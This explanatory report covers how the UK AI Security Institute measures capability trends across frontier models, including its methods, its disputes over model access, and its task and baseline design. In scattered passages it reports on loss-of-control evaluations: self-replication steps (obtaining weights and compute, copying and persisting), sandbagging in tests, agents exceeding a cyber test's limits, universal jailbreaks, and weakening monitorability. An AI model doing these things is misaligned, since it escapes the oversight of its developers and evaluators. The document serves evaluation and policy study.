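# How governments measure and report AI capability trends across many models

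## What these reports are and how they began

A trend report on AI capability combines test results from many AI models, gathered over months or years, to show how their abilities are changing and how fast. A few governments employ teams that run such tests, sometimes on models the public cannot yet use. The main example of a trend report from such a team is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report is based on two years of tests on more than 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day.

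A report on one model is narrower in scope. In April 2026, for example, AISI published an evaluation of how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, did on AISI's cyber tests. Such a report may compare the new model with a few earlier ones, but measuring a rate of change requires running the same tests on models from different dates, under conditions similar enough for the scores to be comparable.

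Public leaderboards also cover many models. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores them on a set of benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and publishes the rankings. AISI, by contrast, withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and did not name the models in the Trends Report. It also does pre-deployment testing, in which it tests some models before their developers release them. Some of the versions it receives have different safeguards (the refusals and filters that developers add to stop misuse) from the public version, so a leaderboard that covers only released models cannot include them.

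Finally, a literature review gathers what other people have found. The obvious example is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Over 100 experts wrote it, and its publishers' release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes it as a synthesis of the evidence. AISI also houses the secretariat for this report, so it is easy to confuse with the Trends Report. But the Trends Report rests mainly on AISI's own measurements, and AISI warned readers not to take it for a review of the field.

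### From the Bletchley summit to a public report

The department employed one AI researcher when AISI's future chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the institute that November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. At the summit, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024 and had more than 30 technical researchers by May.

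AISI published its first technical post on 20 May 2024. It covered five language models already in public use, under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI tested cyber skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must solve a technical problem to reach a hidden string of text. The best models solved more than half of 83 problems meant for high-school students but made little progress on 12 meant for university students. Most of the models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience.

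AISI also tested how well models work unsupervised. It gave them a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It limited the text a model could process in one attempt to 300,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and to 10 million for tasks that could take more than four hours. Two of the models completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks, and no model completed a long one.

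AISI rightly called these results a snapshot, because they cover five models tested in a single month, April 2024, and cannot show a trend. Readers also cannot find a trend by comparing them directly with the 2025 results, because the 2024 cyber problems were mostly public student exercises, while the later figures come from AISI's own tasks.

Meanwhile, AISI was building task suites, fixed sets of tasks that evaluators give to every model, so that it could repeat a test. By November 2024 it had run its suites on 16 models. In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, said that the institute could not release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material, and that it never endorses a model as safe. It did publish some results, one model at a time. In November and December 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations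 of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Until the Trends Report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in the launch post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It said developments were moving so fast that the public needed access to the data too.

### What the Trends Report covers

The report covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023, so it must have tested the older ones after their release. It dated each result by the model's first release, but for some models from before 2025 it had tested a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model, which may be more capable than an earlier one). These models can therefore look better than they were at launch, and AISI acknowledged that this may make progress look slower in places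 than it was.

There are six domains:

- **Cyber:** skills such as finding vulnerabilities in code.
- **Chemistry and biology:** scientific knowledge, the writing of laboratory protocols, and help when an experiment goes wrong.
- **Autonomy skills:** simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, with software tasks of varying length.
- **Loss of control:** abilities that could help a model evade human control, chiefly self-replication (copying itself onto other computers) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test).
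- **Safeguards:** how long AISI's staff, playing attackers, need to get round a developer's protections.
- **Societal impacts:** political persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots, and the use of AI agents in sectors such as finance.

Only part of this is a trend in the strict sense. For example, AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. AISI also relied on other organisations' data for one of its headline findings, the gap between closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, and models whose parameters anyone can download. Closed models have historically led, and AISI put the lead at four to eight months, using benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

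The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report would inform policy decisions, guide work with developers and improve public understanding. The government's press release of the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations or assess real-world risk.

AISI attached two disclaimers to the report. The first is that it does not compare particular models or developers. Because the models are unnamed, readers cannot tell whether a jump came from one company or the whole field.

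The second is that the report "should not be read as a forecast". This is harder to follow, because anyone who learns that a quantity doubles every eight months will extend the trend. AISI partly encourages this by saying in the introduction that the trend could plausibly lead, in the coming years, to what people would widely acknowledge as artificial general intelligence. The disclaimer was still wise, because by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and a reader who had projected the eight-month figure forward would have underestimated progress.

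### The headline figures

The table gives the main results for which AISI published both a start and an end.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time; doubling time roughly eight months | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a human at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
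| Success on self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to human experts | 40% below (2022) | up to 60% above (2025) |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes (first of two models, 2024–2025) | over 7 hours (second model, released six months later) |

The capability figures describe the leading models, not typical ones. AISI's charts use a best-so-far line, a step line that shows the highest score any tested model had reached by each date. The line can rise or stay flat but never fall, so a new model that scores below the previous best does not change it.

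AISI's glossary defines "apprentice-level" as one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity, although its summary puts the same level at under one year. The starting value also differs, from just over 10% in early 2024 in the summary to under 9% in late 2023 in the body of the report. The government's press release used the lower number. Both figures can be true because the dates differ, but anyone who quotes the rise should include the date. The press release is also slightly wrong about the most difficult tasks. When a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time in 2025, officials described such tasks as requiring "up to" ten years of experience, but AISI defines ten years as the minimum.

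The second row gives a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. AISI took the method from METR. The doubling time is how long the best models' time horizon takes to double, estimated from an exponential curve fitted to the results. AISI called its estimate of eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may be shorter.

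The biology row depends on a human baseline, the score of human experts on the same questions. The experts were PhD holders or professionals of similar standing, and they scored 38%. A model that scores 60% higher than they did therefore gets about 61% of the marks (0.38 × 1.6), well short of mastery. The self-replication row covers 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's benchmark, all simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world.

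The last row is the weakest evidence of a trend, because the fortyfold rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak (a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests) compares just two models. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks worked on other recent systems, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The press release presented these two numbers as an improvement "between model generations", but two models are too few to support that claim.

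AISI thinks any error in the capability rows is likely to understate what models can do. Elicitation is the effort evaluators spend on prompts, tools and budget to bring out a model's full ability. AISI admitted that it does not always build a scaffold suited to the model or let the model use as much computing power as it could.

### After December 2025

Later trend work came out as separate publications, most of them on cyber. By late March 2026 AISI had reported on seven models in two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack step by step. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, named the models and gave the shorter doubling time. It used AISI's narrow cyber tasks, self-contained exercises that test skills such as reverse engineering. The newest models were already close to saturating these tasks, scoring so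 high that the test could barely tell them apart. Around the start of July AISI showed that the computing power allowed in a test affects how fast the frontier appears to move. Later that month *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag by four to seven months. On 30 November AISI's leaders published a letter to the Prime Minister about the automation of AI research, which drew on three years of study, according to Inc. Russia. A day later AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, and called the rate of progress since April "striking", as reported in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). On 2 December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) examined whether overseers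 can still catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties they rely on are weakening.

These publications come out faster than an annual report and name models more freely, but they are narrower. AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no comparable update on chemistry and biology, so the public trend line for those subjects appears to end in 2025.

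AISI said it aimed to publish the Trends Report regularly, and the government announced that it was becoming a regular publication. There was no sign of a second edition by early December 2026, almost a year after the first.

No other government appears to publish an equivalent comparison of results across many developers, several domains and multiple years. The closest is the work of CAISI, the US testing body long named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses particular models. In July 2026 it joined AISI to test the cyber skills of one of them, Kimi K3. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, lists as a partner a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the same body under a new name. An international network of government institutes also discusses how to test models,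 but its output so far has concerned methods and joint exercises. Anyone who doubts AISI's trends therefore has no other official trends to compare them with, and has to turn to public benchmarks and private testers such as METR.

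## Getting access to the models

Before a developer releases a closed model, nobody outside can test it without the developer's help. An institute that wants to publish a trend needs that help for every leading model over several years, on similar terms each time. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for this access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could change that.

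### What developers provide

AISI has separate arrangements with each developer. Its posts list a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025), a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards (May 2026), and "voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, access to models before and after release. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed up too, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models with each other.

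AISI usually gets API access to a checkpoint, so its tests send text to a model that stays on the developer's computers. This makes it hard to extend a series of results back to older models. If AISI designs a new task in 2026, it can test a closed model from 2023 on that task only if the developer still offers the model. With an open-weight model, AISI can keep a copy.

AISI also needs developers to switch off some safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack fails the task even if it could have completed it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block such help. Ordinary customers get the filtered version, so AISI cannot fully make up for a missed pre-release test by testing through an ordinary account after launch.

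However, AISI often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further on specialised data). AISI gave this as one reason it may underestimate the most that models can do, particularly in the hands of an attacker. This affects trends less if the same limit applies to every model. But if AISI could fine-tune only some models, or test only some with the filters off, part of a rise in scores could come from better access. The Trends Report did not give the access terms for each model, so readers cannot rule this out.

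### Which models enter the series

AISI tests only some models. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). One way to identify such systems in advance is to look at training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. This approach is sensible, but it can miss a model that is unusually capable despite modest compute. The Trends Report covered frontier models likely to be used in high-stakes settings, and AISI warned that it might not include all recent ones.

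AISI can only ask for a model, and the developer decides whether to provide it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, telling MPs in September 2026 that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a weaker claim than saying that AISI tests every model that sets a record.

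A best-so-far line loses nothing when a weak model is missing, but it does when the strongest one is. Suppose that developers release five models in a year, and that the best time horizon doubles every four months:

| Model | Month of release | Time horizon | Best so far, all tested | Best so far, D missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B | 4 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
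| C | 8 | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| D | 12 | 80 minutes | 80 minutes | not tested |
| E | 12 | 50 minutes | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |

With all five models, the horizon rises eightfold in 12 months, which is three doublings, or one every four months. Without model D, model E holds the record and the rise is only fivefold. That is about 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months (12 ÷ 2.3). A reader would also think the best model can handle 50-minute tasks, when the true figure is 80 minutes.

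If C is missing instead, the line stays at 20 minutes from month 4 to month 12 and then rises to 80. The rate over the whole year is still one doubling every four months, but progress appears to stall and then jump. A gap at the start can make progress look too fast. If AISI had missed A and begun with a weaker model that managed 5 minutes, it would have counted four doublings, one every three months. So a missing model can lower the line but never raise it, though it can make the estimated rate too high or too low.

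AISI checked how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on single models. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. These changes are small, which is reassuring, but the checks cover only models that somebody has tested. The models AISI never receives are also unlikely to be a random sample. If developers and governments hold back a model because it is unusually capable, the missing models will tend to be those that would have changed the estimate most.

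### When a model changes after the first test

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which by May had outperformed the version in the first report and become the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI concluded that capabilities can improve notably without a new release. If its access had ended after the test for the April launch, its trend data would have kept the weaker result.

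Later checkpoints also distort a trend when AISI dates them by the model's first release, as it did in the Trends Report. In the invented series, suppose A managed 10 minutes at launch but AISI tested a later checkpoint that managed 14. The doubling time would appear to be 4.8 months instead of four, because going from 14 minutes to 80 takes only 2.5 doublings. If D had improved instead, from 80 minutes to 110, the doubling time would appear to be 3.5 months. AISI could avoid both errors by dating each checkpoint separately, provided developers tell it when they made each one.

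### The disputes of September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). ITPro was relaying a Financial Times report in which UK officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

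Mint quoted Anthropic as explaining that only a set of US organisations had the model. The company also said it was working with the US government to widen access, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access, and that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

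The dispute then widened. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model because the companies are American. Mint added that the White House wanted time to secure US systems before partners received the models.

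A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The British government said publicly that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, but it did not address the request.

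It is not clear whether the White House request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* (2026) presented it as the cause, but neither LBC nor ITPro dated the request, which became public more than three weeks after the model's launch. If the policy was as long-standing as the US official claimed, it could explain the exclusion. It would then be unclear why AISI could test GPT-6 Astra early, though US agencies may have finished with that model first.

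On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed course after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because Gemini is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name all the models under test, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express noted. He said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models, but conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

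Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days. The Politico and Telegraph reports were also exactly 17 days apart, so AISI may have gone without models for a shorter or longer time. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 had begun by 1 September, and AISI's list of posts up to late October includes none devoted to that model.

Since then there has been clear evidence that AISI has had access to OpenAI's models. When AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* (2026), the public version has stricter safeguards. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI planned to run the same test on other companies' models. There seems to have been no similar public evidence that AISI had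 access to Anthropic's newest models by early December. The government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026), but more funding does not give AISI access to a model that its developer or the US government withholds.

### AISI's own pause

AISI also stopped some testing itself. On 28 July 2026 it discovered that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of a cyber test. It ended all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models, according to the *Incident Report*. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design.

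On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume "most" evaluation activity. That wording implies that some tests remained on hold, and AISI described the work so far as a first phase.

The pause lasted about nine weeks. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by more than a third in that time. A pause still damages trend data less than a refusal does, because AISI can test the models afterwards and enter them at their release dates. AISI also continued some testing. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and published results from simulations with it on 28 September.

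AISI had allowed open internet access in this cyber-range test so that the models would have the same tools as a human attacker. If the new controls reduce later models' access, their scores on the ranges may not be comparable with earlier ones. The narrow cyber tasks should be less affected, since AISI said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

### Voluntary access or a legal right

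Under a voluntary system, a company can leave its best model out of the series without breaking any rule. A legal right to test would make such gaps rarer, though it would not remove them all, and it could make companies somewhat less cooperative. Companies have voluntarily given AISI models with their filters off and, in the case of Mythos Preview, a second checkpoint. If they were legally required to give access, they might supply only what the law required.

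The wording of the law would therefore matter a great deal. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not explain what this means in practice. To produce a complete series, a law would have to cover each leading model and its important later checkpoints, and require developers to provide versions without safeguards and keep old models available for retesting. AISI said in October 2026 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers.

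A British law would also have limited reach over American companies. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK, but that condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone outside the US. The US can also bar foreign users from a model, as it temporarily did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to ITPro. If British law required a company to give access during such a ban, the company could not obey both governments.

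The US government has much more leverage, although its own system is formally voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 provided for developers to share models with the government 30 days before wider release and ruled out making this a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026). By August, Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), which relied on CNBC's anonymous sources.

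The planned US review would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Excluding open-weight models matters little for measuring trends, because anyone can download and test them on the day they come out. CAISI is therefore probably better placed than AISI to build a complete series of results for American models, even without a legal right to test them, but it does not appear to have published one.

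## Choosing tasks and setting human baselines

AISI needs tasks that it can give both to current models and to those of later years. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, AISI, December 2024) lists three properties of a good test: its results are easy to interpret, its tasks resemble what real users do, and evaluators can run it on each new model without much labour.

The most informative studies can be too slow to repeat for many models. The best way to find out whether AI helps people with laboratory work is a human uplift study, in which one group does a task with an AI model and a control group does it with only the internet. Such a study can take weeks, and AISI could hardly repeat it for 30 models, so it measures trends mostly with tests that software can mark. These tests are easy enough to repeat for years, but they measure something narrower than what governments want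 to know.

### Question sets and long written tasks

AISI has one question set for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It tries to write original questions because a model may have memorised the answers to published ones during training. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that AISI mostly avoids multiple choice because a model can find the right option by ruling out the others. Each question comes with guidance on what makes an answer correct, partially correct or incorrect. The partially correct category is useful for tracking trends because a model's score can rise before it gets answers fully right.

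Another language model, the autograder, grades the answers. If it became more lenient as models' answers changed in style, scores would rise without any gain in ability. AISI therefore rechecks the autograder when a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family. Human experts typically grade 50 of the new model's answers for each question set. AISI then measures how well their grades agree with the autograder's using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. AISI's finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90.

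Long-form tasks require the model to write complete instructions for a piece of laboratory work, which would take a human expert several hours. One task is to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The autograder scores the instructions from 0 to 10 using a rubric in which each score requires everything the lower scores require, plus something more. Instructions that score below 5 lack an essential component, and AISI calls those that score 5 or more "feasible".

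A threshold like this makes the results sensitive to strict or lenient marking. On the petunia task, the autograder passed 86% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. But when AISI gave human experts a small sample of responses the autograder had passed, they downgraded more than 70%. The experts used the same rubric, and the autograder had been too lenient about a detail it required. If every downgrade meant a score below 5, and the sample was typical of o1-preview, the true share of feasible responses would be under 26% (0.86 × 0.3). This figure is very rough because AISI normally samples only five passed responses per task.

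Pencharz and colleagues found that the autograder's scores correlated strongly with experts' grades after several rounds of work on the rubric and grading instructions. But little of that work carried over to new tasks, so AISI has to repeat most of it for each one.

### Cyber tasks and their difficulty levels

In agent tasks, a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Marking is often simpler here, because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text or reached the required state. AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four levels, according to the experience a human would need:

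| Level | Human experience in cybersecurity | Tasks in the 70-task subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but some technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | At least 10 years | 8 |

By July 2026 the full suite had 96 tasks, but AISI used the 70-task subset to compare new models with old ones. Suppose a model solves 42 of the 70 tasks, or 60%. If AISI then added 26 harder tasks and the model solved 5 of them, its score would fall to 49% (47 of 96), although the model had not changed. A fixed subset avoids this problem, though models will eventually solve nearly all of it.

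The average over all 70 tasks also hides a lot. A model could solve every task in the two easier levels and none in the others, and it would still score 61% (43 of 70). Results for each level are therefore more informative, but they rest on fewer tasks. AISI calculates the standard error of a score, a measure of its uncertainty, from the success rate on each task:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

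If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, the standard deviation of its scores across tasks is about 0.5. The standard error of its average score is then about 3 percentage points for 280 questions, 10 points for the 25 apprentice tasks and 18 points for the eight expert tasks. Repeating each task ten times, as AISI usually did for the Trends Report, does not reduce this error, which comes from the small number of tasks. The rise in expert-level scores is therefore harder to measure precisely than the rise at apprentice level.

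Readers should also check which tasks a figure covers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, a set that is neither the full suite nor the 70-task subset, so its averages should not be plotted on the same line as those from the July post.

The Trends Report defines apprentice level as one to three years of experience in its glossary, but as under one year in its summary. The glossary's definition is probably the right one. Practitioner level starts at three years, so if apprentice level ended at one year, there would be no level for people with between one and three years of experience. AISI also used one to three years in July 2026. The summary contrasts apprentice-level tasks in 2023 with expert-level tasks in 2025, so defining apprentice level as under one year makes the jump look larger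 than it was.

### "The Last Ones"

Even the expert-level tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many computers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a cyber range that AISI built as a first attempt to measure whether models can carry out such an attack. The range simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to complete a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, compared with 12 hours for the longest single-skill task.

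Long chains are difficult because small failure rates compound. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and only one try at each would finish all 32 steps 19% of the time (0.95³²). In practice models can try again, so this is only an illustration. AISI reports the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full successes, so it can compare progress even among models that never finish.

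The range is easier than a well-defended network because it has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that useful tests now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also noted that such tests cost far more and depend on the defenders' skill. This dependence is a serious problem for measuring trends, because a model could score lower than the previous one just because it faced a better defender. Automated defences would be easier to keep the same across tests, but less realistic than a human team.

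### What the human baselines measure

AISI compares models with human experts using the experts' scores on written questions and the time an expert needs to complete cyber and software tasks.

Experts scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions. The scores are low partly because AISI deliberately made the questions difficult, but they also depend on who took part and under what conditions. AISI accepted professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, in place of a PhD, and a policy specialist may know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist. According to Data Phoenix, the experts in AISI's May 2024 tests had web search and up to an hour, but the 2025 baselines may come from different questions and conditions.

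How people are paid also affects a human baseline. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported that when AISI paid people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to questions that looked too hard and moved on. This lowers the human score and makes models look better by comparison. AISI has tried to limit the problem by working with people it knows and by asking colleagues to look for ways to cheat the payment scheme. To judge a baseline, a reader needs to know the number of experts, their fields, the time and tools they had, and how they were paid.

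AISI's claim that models exceed biology experts by up to 60% depends heavily on the baseline, because the 60% is relative to the experts' score. The best model therefore scored 61%, whereas a gap of 60 percentage points would have put it at 98%. The chart in the AISI report confirms this by setting the experts' score at 1.0 and showing models relative to that. AISI's figures for troubleshooting, which tests advice on experiments that have gone wrong, also point to a relative gap. Experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which means about 84% if the gap is relative but an impossible 134% if it is in percentage points.

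The table shows what the same "60% above experts" would mean on several of AISI's tests, and how far above the experts a perfect score would be.

| Test | Experts' score | Score 60% above experts | Lead of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 61% | 163% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 70% | 127% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 77% | 108% |
| Image-based bacteriology task | 64% | impossible | 56% |

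A model can beat the experts by a larger percentage when their score is lower. This also makes comparisons between subjects misleading. A model that scored 50% on both question sets would be 32% above the experts in biology but only 4% above them in chemistry. So when AISI reported that chemistry was "catching up" with biology, part of the gap may have come from the higher human baseline in chemistry. Publishing the raw score next to the relative one would solve this.

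In May 2026 AISI said that it had timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI had few measured times for those. Errors in these estimates matter most for the newest models, because the longest tasks determine how far ahead they are. The equivalent chart in the Trends Report used expert estimates of task length. If AISI replaced some of those estimates with measured times between the two publications, that change could explain part of the difference between the time horizons they report.

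### Trends in biology, chemistry and self-replication

In biology, model scores rose from about 23% of the marks in 2022 (40% below the experts) to about 61% in 2025, and a model first passed the experts in early 2024. In chemistry, models passed the experts in the third quarter of 2024. The exact quarter is less certain than the overall rise, because models would have passed a slightly stronger group of experts later.

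Models also got better at giving practical advice. The first model to beat experts at written troubleshooting came out in mid-2024, and by December 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do so. Models took about a year longer to beat experts on questions with photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies, so beating experts on one skill did not mean beating them on related ones. Similarly, when AISI gave models tools for designing pieces of DNA, the models became good at finding the right sequences in databases but still struggled to complete a whole design.

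AISI first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, in late 2024. These results come from long-form tasks, so the problem of lenient marking applies to them too. But AISI also had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory and found that they could work. These tests are much better evidence than an autograder's score, but they cover only selected protocols and cannot confirm every point on the trend line.

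For self-replication, AISI used its own benchmark, RepliBench. The 11 tasks used to measure the rise from under 5% to over 60% fall into four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the parameters that make it work), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there. One task requires passing a financial service's identity checks. Two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. If the benchmark's other nine tasks are harder on average, results for the full benchmark would be lower.

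A model that averages 60% can also have a much lower chance of replicating, because it must complete every stage. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but worse at copying themselves and staying in place. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of two early stages and a 30% chance at each of two later ones would average 60% but have only a 7% chance of completing all four. In the real world it would also have to avoid detection. AISI concluded that current models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment, and it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

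### From test scores to real effects

AISI has some evidence that AI helps people, in addition to scoring highly by itself. In one of its studies, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing a virus from genetic material). Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to misread, however. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the increase in probability depends on how well the control group did:

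| Success with internet only | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

AISI did not give the control group's success rate alongside the odds, and "almost five times more likely" is roughly right only if that rate was very low. Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this in a real laboratory, but the 4.7 figure concerns what people wrote, and the laboratory checks covered selected protocols.

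A larger study tested whether novices could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised controlled trial run from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and up to eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance so they could not choose a favourable outcome afterwards.

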